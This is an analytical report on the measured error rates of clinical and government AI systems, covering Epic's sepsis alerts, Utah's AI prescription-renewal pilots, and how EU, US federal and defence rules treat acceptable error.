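It also protects the reference standard. The Houston study counted a patient as having sepsis only if there was an order for a blood culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ damage. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for someone whose organ damage has another cause, the false alarm can be recorded as a case of sepsis. The alerts were live in Houston and in the four-system study, so both may have overstated the model's accuracy. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had stayed in line with earlier years, which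 suggests that the effect was small in their study.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England, ran a silent trial of the revised model in 2024, before considering whether to use it. The hospitals retrained the model on about 250,000 of their own earlier encounters and recorded its scores for 198,494 new ones. Dutta and colleagues then checked the scores against three standard definitions of sepsis, each at a cut-off that balanced sensitivity and specificity:

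| Definition | Main use | Base rate | Area under the curve | Precision | Patients checked per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 9 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 15 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 17 |

The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it under the SEP-1 definition, but its precision was higher under Sepsis-3 because that definition classifies more than twice as many patients as having sepsis.

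Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the balanced cut-off was 9. It gave a sensitivity of 82% and a median warning of 3.4 hours, but flagged 21% of all patients, or about 250 a day across the system's nine hospitals. Raising the cut-off flagged fewer patients, but precision never passed 50%, even at scores that few patients reached. The researchers concluded that the model was worth using only where a false positive does little harm.

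Three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system, near Boston, also ran the model silently, but without retraining it. They used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 62% and six false alerts for every true one. Performance differed widely by age. The model caught 35% of cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69, but it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. A hospital could reasonably set different cut-offs for the two groups.

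The ratio of six false alerts to each true one comes from judging each patient by their highest score, as most studies do. But a patient who stays four days receives 384 scores, and staff see the alerts as they happen. When the researchers instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the area under the curve fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per true alert rose from six to 24.

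Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff, and Wong and colleagues recommend it. In the Tufts data, muting for eight hours lowered the area further, to 0.53, because an early false alarm could block a later, useful alert. That result probably exaggerates the harm. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list, nurses may be monitoring them while alerts are muted. If nurses dismiss the first alert, muting could be dangerous. A silent trial can't show which would happen because nobody sees the alerts.

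### From accuracy to earlier treatment

A model can perform worse than its vendor reported and still help. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined a different product in two children's emergency departments, where an alert to a nurse led staff to meet to discuss the child. The model was less accurate than the vendor had reported.

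After the hospitals introduced the alert, children with sepsis received fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average. Antibiotics came 10 minutes sooner, a change on the edge of statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% to 4.7% of cases, a drop that could be due to chance. The share of visits recorded as sepsis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the extra cases were milder ones that staff would previously have missed, the death rate would have fallen even without any improvement in treatment.

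The same doubt applies to the best result for Epic's original model. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. They warn that the study identified cases from billing codes and that greater awareness of sepsis may have added milder cases to the count. To separate the effect of the alerts from these factors, a hospital would need to assign the alerts at random, as MASAI did with AI-supported reading.

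Duke University instead developed its own system, Sepsis Watch, for its emergency department, and a routine for responding to the alerts. The workload was manageable, with an average of 14 patients a day meeting the criteria for sepsis and seven at high risk, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Duke's team cautioned in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that its experience might not apply to other hospitals. The team also warned of a feedback loop in which the system prompts treatment for people who never develop sepsis and a later version learns from their records.

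Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took up the first concern in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, testing the model on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Summa Health, a community health system. Wong and colleagues cite this study and rate the discrimination reported for Sepsis Watch as generally better than that of Epic's revised model. The comparison is loose because emergency patients are easier to rank by risk than ward patients. In Mass General Brigham's silent trial, Epic's model predicted sepsis over the next eight hours with an area under the curve of 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care.

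Health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, according to Wong and colleagues, who cite a 2025 paper on American hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Hospitals also don't always replace a tool that has tested badly elsewhere. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, that used the revised model, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

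## Staged approval of AI prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI that renews prescriptions. It has handled real patients' requests from the start, whereas hospitals that ran Epic's sepsis model silently could measure its errors before anyone acted on an alert. The plan is for doctors to check every decision the AI makes at first, and only a small sample later. The developer, Doctronic, also runs a medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Its contract with the state lists the rates it must measure but sets no required level for any of them.

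### The agreement

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2025, the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the program in January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

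A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares the prescription with pharmacy records and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or sends the request to a doctor. The AI can renew about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, blood pressure pills and blood thinners. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

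The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), divides the pilot into three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

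The state later changed the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once doctors have checked 250 prescriptions in that group. This improves on the original rule, under which 250 patients spread over 190 drugs would have averaged little more than one per drug, and a good record with cholesterol pills could have helped release blood thinners from advance review. A rarely prescribed drug may still account for very few of its group's 250 prescriptions.

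Doctronic must report every month how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients "of which Participant becomes aware". The contract does not require routine follow-up with patients after a renewal to check for harm.

Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. No particular error rate or injury triggers a pause.

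### Benchmarks without numbers

The contract lists "benchmarks" for each phase but gives no numbers for them. The first-phase benchmarks are the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which doctors agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy. The second phase adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and the third adds customer satisfaction and speed. The office has to approve the move from the first phase to the second, but neither the contract nor the state's summary of the amendment includes a pass mark.

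A later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, does set a minimum rate of agreement with doctors. According to a comparison of the two programs by the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000 to pass. The office's FAQ says a typical AI tool must meet "a numeric agreement rate" with doctors before it advances, which describes Legion's agreement but not the earlier one.

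Legion's AI can therefore have at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first stage about one time in eight, but would almost certainly fail the second. There is no published explanation of how these limits were chosen, and agreement is an imperfect measure, but everyone knows in advance what counts as failure, whereas for Doctronic the state has to decide that after seeing the results.

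### The 99.2% figure

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The result persuaded the founders that the AI could renew prescriptions safely and impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

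A rate of 99.2% means four mismatches in 500. The Wilson interval runs from 98.0% to 99.7%, so the sample was large enough. But the study tested a different task from renewal. Urgent care patients usually have a new complaint, and the clinician has to diagnose it and decide how to treat it. In a renewal, the diagnosis and the drug are already settled, and the question is whether the drug is still right for the patient. The answer may depend on a blood test or a new diagnosis that the patient doesn't mention. For example, a person whose blood pressure pill is damaging their kidneys may feel well.

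The definition of a match also seems generous. The AI's first diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in only 81% of cases and differed in the other 95. Only four treatment plans failed to match, so at least 91 of those 95 patients had plans that counted as the same despite the different diagnoses. That can be reasonable, because many minor infections call for the same rest and fluids. But it makes the 99.2% match rate for treatment plans weak evidence that the AI would detect when a long-term drug has become unsuitable.

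### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. A second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% too cautious.

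For every 1,000 requests, those rates give:

| | First doctor would renew | First doctor wants more information or review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalates | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

If an escalation counts as a flag, the AI's precision was 69% and its specificity was 88%. Its sensitivity was 75%, so the AI recommended renewal for a quarter of the patients whose requests the first doctor would have held back. The headline figure of 91% does not reflect this because it leaves out the escalated cases. If the second doctor's approval settles a dispute, only 22 of the 65 disputed renewals remain, and sensitivity rises to 90%.

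The AI's questions were clearly useful. If it had approved everything, the first doctor would have agreed with 74% of its approvals rather than 91%.

The doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the 65 disputed renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, so those renewals were not necessarily dangerous. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would move the cut-off, and some of the extra approvals would probably be wrong.

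Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size. If doctors had reviewed 180 recommended renewals, which is 72% of 250, the 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be 86% to 94%. Both the top of that range and the 97% that Doctronic reached with two reviewers are below Legion's first pass mark.

### What agreement with a doctor measures

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, which may have given them a reason to be lenient, though they objected to one renewal in eleven. They also reviewed the AI's decisions without first making their own, and the mammogram experiment with misleading AI suggestions found that even experienced radiologists can be swayed in this situation. Doctronic could reduce the problem by having some doctors decide before they see the AI's recommendation, much as Britain's benefit caseworkers don't see the model's risk score.

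The second review was also one-sided because, according to Fierce Healthcare, the second doctor looked only at renewals the first had questioned. It could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two doctors each objected to 9% of renewals at random, at least one of them would approve 99.2% of cases, however good or bad the AI was. The actual figure of 97% is lower because the second doctor upheld about a third of the first doctor's objections, far more than chance would produce. At least some of the objections were therefore about real features of the case, not just one doctor's caution.

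In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, officials made the stronger claim that reviewers agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other". The comparison is sensible, because an AI shouldn't be expected to agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other. But equal rates can hide very different mistakes. Two doctors might disagree about whether a six-month-old blood test is recent enough, while the AI might disagree with both about a patient who has started bleeding. The slides also don't give the rate at which reviewers agreed with each other.

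A more serious limitation is that the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the doctor would both miss it, and their agreement would count as a success. Adding more reviewers with the same file would not reveal the error. To find such cases, someone would have to compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records, or check on the patients some months later.

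Results also depend on how strict the reviewers' standard is. In an August 2026 census of AI medical scribes, which draft a doctor's notes of a visit, reviewers flagged 28% of notes under one standard and 97% under a stricter one. A hospital willing to accept flags on up to 30% of notes would have approved the scribes only under the looser standard.

Doctronic's results also vary with what counts as an error, though less dramatically. The error rate among recommended renewals is 9% if one doctor's objection counts as an error, and 3% if it takes two. If only a serious risk counts, it may be zero. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that Doctronic had rated the risk in every reported disagreement as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Risk ratings are probably the most useful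 of these measures, since a missing blood test matters much more for some drugs than for others, but these ratings also came from the company.

### What 250 clean cases and an audit can show

If doctors find no serious error in a group's first 250 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the 3/n rule, or up to 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If the next 1,000 cases also have no serious errors, the limit falls to 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot can't establish that without many more cases.

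An AI that made a serious error in one renewal out of 200 would get through the first 250 without one about 29% of the time. In the next 1,000 it would make about five, and doctors would probably notice. By then, however, the pharmacy might already have handed over the pills. This is the main cost of the second phase, in which doctors still review everything but can no longer prevent a mistake. (Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will review only 10% of cases in that phase, which is much less than the contract requires.)

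In the third phase, doctors review at most 10% of renewals. Of 10,000 renewals, they would see 1,000:

| Serious errors in 10,000 renewals | Expected in a 10% audit | Never reviewed | Chance that the audit includes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12 | 108 | Almost zero |
| 24 | 2.4 | 21.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 35% |

A 5% audit has a 60% chance of missing all ten errors in the last row. It can reveal that a system has become much worse, which protects later patients, but it does little for those whose renewals were already wrong. Even when it finds a bad renewal, the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks.

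The state could make the same number of reviews more useful by concentrating them on riskier drugs. A random 10% of all renewals will mostly be the most common prescriptions, while an error with a blood thinner could be fatal. Pharmacists provide another check because they can refer any AI renewal to a Doctronic doctor, but they see even less of the patient's history.

### The licensing board's objections

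The state's Medical Licensing Board, which helps regulate doctors, was not consulted before the launch. Its chair said that he and his colleagues learned of the program from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the program's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signatories argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. They warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

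The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still checking every renewal. It added that the state could cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met", but didn't give the benchmarks. It also suggested that the board had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

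The reply is a good reason not to stop the first phase, when a doctor approves each prescription. It doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when no clinician will reassess most patients before a renewal.

In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed that objection in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), arguing that ordinary renewals often fall short of the board's ideal. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. The office concluded that requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold it to a higher standard than several of the ways patients already get refills. The requirement would also exclude many of the people the service is meant to help, since an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider.

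The memo acknowledges that this comparison is weak, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. Past records also matter most for long-term conditions. The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and should record the reason if they decline both.

The office's comparison with ordinary practice would be much stronger if it included an error rate for doctors' renewals. The office acknowledges that national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited. Utah could have independent doctors assess a random sample of ordinary renewals alongside Doctronic's, with full records and without knowing which were which. It could then set a non-inferiority margin, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did.

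The memo also proposed tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for example, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned surgery, and refer any worrying answer to a doctor. Patients would need to see a doctor after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list.

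Responsibility for mistakes is less clear. The office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service and proposed deleting a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Each renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, and the office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for such doctors as "untouched". But in Doctronic's contract, the licensing division agrees not to enforce several rules on professional conduct against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber, though patients can still sue.

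Other critics worried about the program's future. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, considered most of the drugs low-risk but warned of "scope creep". The state has since listed her among its healthcare AI advisers.

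### The expected benefits

The case for the pilot is that people stop taking useful drugs when renewals are slow or inconvenient. The office's memo cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100–300 billion. New patients in Utah can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI can finish a renewal in minutes and works at night and in several languages.

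These benefits could justify accepting some errors, because an unnecessary delay can also harm a patient. But the 125,000 deaths have many causes. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, but he included people who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal doesn't help them much. The benefit depends on how many Doctronic patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and for how long. The office wrote in its status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

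### Outside review and new companies

The state has begun an independent evaluation of Doctronic's results, but the findings do not appear to be public. In an earlier outside test, specialists who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, which the office judged unlikely to harm ordinary users. Further evaluation matters because an article in JAMA Health Forum had criticised the limited evidence available before the launch, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

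Utah expanded the program in October 2026 by announcing three more pilots, which could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its AI can diagnose acne and prescribe a first treatment, though only creams and other topical drugs.

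ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors will approve the prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients in advance and do daily reviews of those for the next 500. After that, they will check a weekly sample. According to Nolla, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations.

According to the state's FAQ, this kind of pilot passes with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", such as pregnancy. A lower agreement threshold than Legion's makes sense because a poor choice of acne cream usually does less harm than a poorly judged antidepressant. A separate limit for dangerous errors is also a good idea, but only patients who should trigger a hard stop test it. If ten such patients applied and the AI stopped all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

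The FAQ also requires a company running such a pilot to report any severe harm within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors, a trigger that Doctronic's contract lacks. Outside firms and academic health organisations are to check the companies' decision records. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported the use of outside evaluators in October. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

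Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's software might also need the FDA's permission. The FDA had signalled in July that it didn't plan to intervene over Doctronic, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctronic told the Associated Press that month that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company was still in the first phase seven months into the partnership. The partnership's original 12-month term ended in October. The office can extend the agreement, but its FAQ doesn't state whether it has.

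## What laws and official rules ask of error rates

Utah's contract with Doctronic lists error rates to measure but limits none of them. The general rules on AI in Europe and the United States take much the same approach. They require institutions to test a system or judge its risks, but none of these five names a maximum error rate:

| Rule | What it asks | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
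| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | The provider |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" level of accuracy | The provider |
| Memorandum M-25-21, for US federal agencies | Testing and a signed acceptance of the risk | An agency official |
| Directive 3000.09, for US weapons | Realistic testing and few failures | Senior Pentagon officials |
| AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary | Measurement of risks | The organisation |

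### Acceptable risk in the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that help decide who gets welfare benefits, but not military systems. Most of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. A city that builds its own classifier, as Amsterdam did, is also a provider.

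The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep reviewing them throughout the system's life. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. For eye-screening software, a missed case and a needless referral could be separate hazards, in which case a low rate of one would not excuse an unacceptable rate of the other.

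The article doesn't define "acceptable". It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", which can't apply literally to one kind of error alone. It is always feasible to eliminate false positives with a classifier that flags nobody, but that classifier would miss every true case.

Legal scholars have tried to supply a workable test. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the approach in the Commission's original draft unworkable and argued for reasonableness and cost–benefit judgements. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the final wording to a principle from safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This usually means reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. For the imaginary benefit agency, raising the cut-off from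 50 to 70 would spare 392 honest people an investigation but miss 60 more frauds. Under this principle, the agency would have to compare those two harms, as it does under the rule for choosing a cut-off.

The testing rules in Article 9 come closest to a numerical limit. Before putting a system on the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses both the metrics and the thresholds. One maker of sepsis software could set a minimum sensitivity of 60% and another 80%, and both could comply if they could defend their choices. Having to set a threshold at all is still a real requirement. Amsterdam never set one for bias, and Michigan doesn't seem to have set one for false accusations.

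The European Commission's *Article 15* requires accuracy to be "appropriate" throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Buyers therefore get a figure, but it can depend heavily on the definition of a case and the timing of the scores, as it did for Epic's sepsis model. Article 15 itself doesn't require the provider to name the reference standard it used.

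National regulators can dispute a provider's judgement, though some parts will be easier to check than others. The compliance checklist in *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, treats the documentation of error rates as a yes-or-no question, but it leaves whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use to be assessed in context.

### Late standards and later deadlines

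Technical standards are supposed to make these phrases more concrete, but they are late. The law presumes that a provider who follows an official European standard meets the requirements it covers, so an error rate in a standard would matter a great deal. Article 15 also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help providers measure accuracy in the same way but would not settle how much accuracy is enough.

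The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the late standards among the reasons why compliance had become harder than expected. It also postponed the duties in Articles 9 and 15, which were due to start in August 2026:

- **2 December 2027** is the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, access to essential services.
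- **2 August 2028** is the date for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030** is the deadline for systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the duties began.

Other systems already on the market or in use remain exempt until their designs change significantly. A Dutch city that started using a benefit classifier in November 2027 would have until August 2030 to comply. Article 9 does not yet require any provider to convince a regulator that its system's remaining risk is acceptable.

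### Testing and signatures in US agencies

American federal agencies already have to comply with their rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21. Its strictest section covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The memo presumes that detecting benefit fraud and diagnosing patients are high-impact uses. Before deploying such a system, an agency must:

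1. Test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the vendor won't share the model, the agency can send it test cases and examine the outputs.
2. Write an impact assessment that covers the data, the possible harms, and the expected benefits compared with the agency's existing process.
3. Have someone at the agency who did not help develop the system review the assessment.
4. Obtain a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

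The signature is valuable because it makes someone answerable. No public document names the official who accepted the error rate of SKYNET or Lavender. But the official who signs doesn't have to state what error rate is acceptable. The memo also allows the agency to support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so an assessment can be favourable without a measured error rate.

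After deployment, the agency must monitor the system and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. If the agency can't meet the requirements, it must stop using the system.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these duties after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate that decision, must renew it every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt out when possible. The memo sets no maximum size for a pilot. Amsterdam's pilot, with 1,582 real applications, might well have qualified under such a rule.

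The testing duties also do not apply to intelligence agencies such as the NSA. The memo's definition of AI leaves out systems that follow only human-written rules, so MiDAS would have been exempt even if a federal agency had run it.

### What agencies have reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required practices or shut down the systems that lacked them. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and some did not reply. The Departments of Labor and Veterans Affairs reported full compliance. Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses in operation after retiring four others or moving them back to development. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services were among the departments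 that had posted no update. FedScoop found very few waivers, including one for a document-search tool at Los Alamos that the Department of Energy had not classed as high-impact.

Government Executive (2026) reported 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 federal inventory. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of the budget office's data, agencies had reported completed testing for 45 of them and testing in progress for 82. They gave no answer for the other 318. The missing answers don't prove that agencies broke the rules, because many of those systems were not yet in use. But the 45 completed tests seem inconsistent with the VA's report, since there would be at least 90 if the VA had finished testing all 90 of its systems. Either the data leave out the VA's update, or the VA counted unfinished tests as compliance.

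The tabulation shows only whether agencies tested their systems, not how often the systems were wrong. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also found that details of risk practices were often missing or marked "in progress" for systems already in use.

Whether a use counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies decided another 110 uses were not high-impact, though the memo presumes they are, many because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thought it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision at all. Britain's model for benefit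 advances might fall outside the American rule, since caseworkers never see its score.

Even offices in the same department apply the test differently. Brookings gives the example of PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. One Justice Department office listed it as high-impact, while another listed what appears to be the same tool as not high-impact. The VA labeled 215 of its 367 AI uses high-impact, while Health and Human Services labeled two of its 447.

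### Autonomous weapons

One purpose of the Department of Defense's policy *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures. This aim gives developers a direction but doesn't define how few failures are acceptable.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy that adapts. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before development, and a similar group must approve it again before it enters service. Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including those that attack only targets a person has selected and those that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles under human supervision. The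 deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but no major new limits.

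A larger gap concerns software that finds targets for people to attack. Under the directive's definition, a system like Maven is not an autonomous weapon, even if an officer approves its suggestions within seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The law of targeting applies to each strike whichever definition is used, but it doesn't set an error rate either.

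A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, or by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

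Realistic testing also needs staff to check the tests. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent operational testing office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size.

### Why the US risk framework sets no tolerance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework sorts the work into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *RISED* that the framework calls for quantitative evidence but doesn't prescribe metrics or thresholds.

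NIST reasons that acceptable risk depends on the use, the organisation's aims and legal duties, and norms that change over time. A missed fraud can harm one benefit agency more than another, so this reasoning is sound, though incomplete.

NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk, but the risk often falls on other people. A bank that approves a fraudulent payment may lose its own money. By contrast, claimants bore most of the harm from false accusations by Michigan's unemployment agency, and an organisation in that position has little reason to choose a strict limit on errors.

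### Where RISED's numbers come from

Bellibatlu and colleagues propose default pass marks for healthcare software, so that a hospital doesn't have to start from nothing. Their main limits are:

| What the test measures | Default limit | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose result flips when staff record the same facts differently | Under 5% | A common error tolerance in research on clinical prediction |
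| Gap in the area under the ROC curve between the best and worst groups | 0.05 | The "spirit" of FDA expectations, and defaults in fairness software |
| Patients whose result changes when the cut-off moves | 10% | A larger change would be substantial |
| Time to process a group of patients | Half a second | The needs of an interactive tool |

For the first three, a system passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the limit, and fails only if the whole interval is on the wrong side. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive and a larger test is needed. This rule is sound and separates a bad result from a lack of data. The trials of IDx-DR and AI-supported breast screening used similar rules.

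The limits themselves are weaker, because none comes from weighing the harm of one error against another. Bellibatlu and colleagues call them starting values that users should recalibrate. In one of their checks, the same system with the same patients failed the first test at a limit of 5% and passed it at 7.5%. A hospital that recalibrates the limits is again choosing its own tolerance, as NIST leaves it to do.

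By default, RISED's "Sensitivity" test moves the cut-off between 10% and 90% and finds the largest share of patients whose classification changes. (Sensitivity usually means the share of true cases flagged.) A system can pass only if at most 10% of patients score between 10% and the usual cut-off, and at most 10% between the usual cut-off and 90%. So about 80% or more must score below 10% or above 90%. If most patients really have a risk of 20% or 30%, a well-calibrated model has to fail, while an overconfident one can pass.

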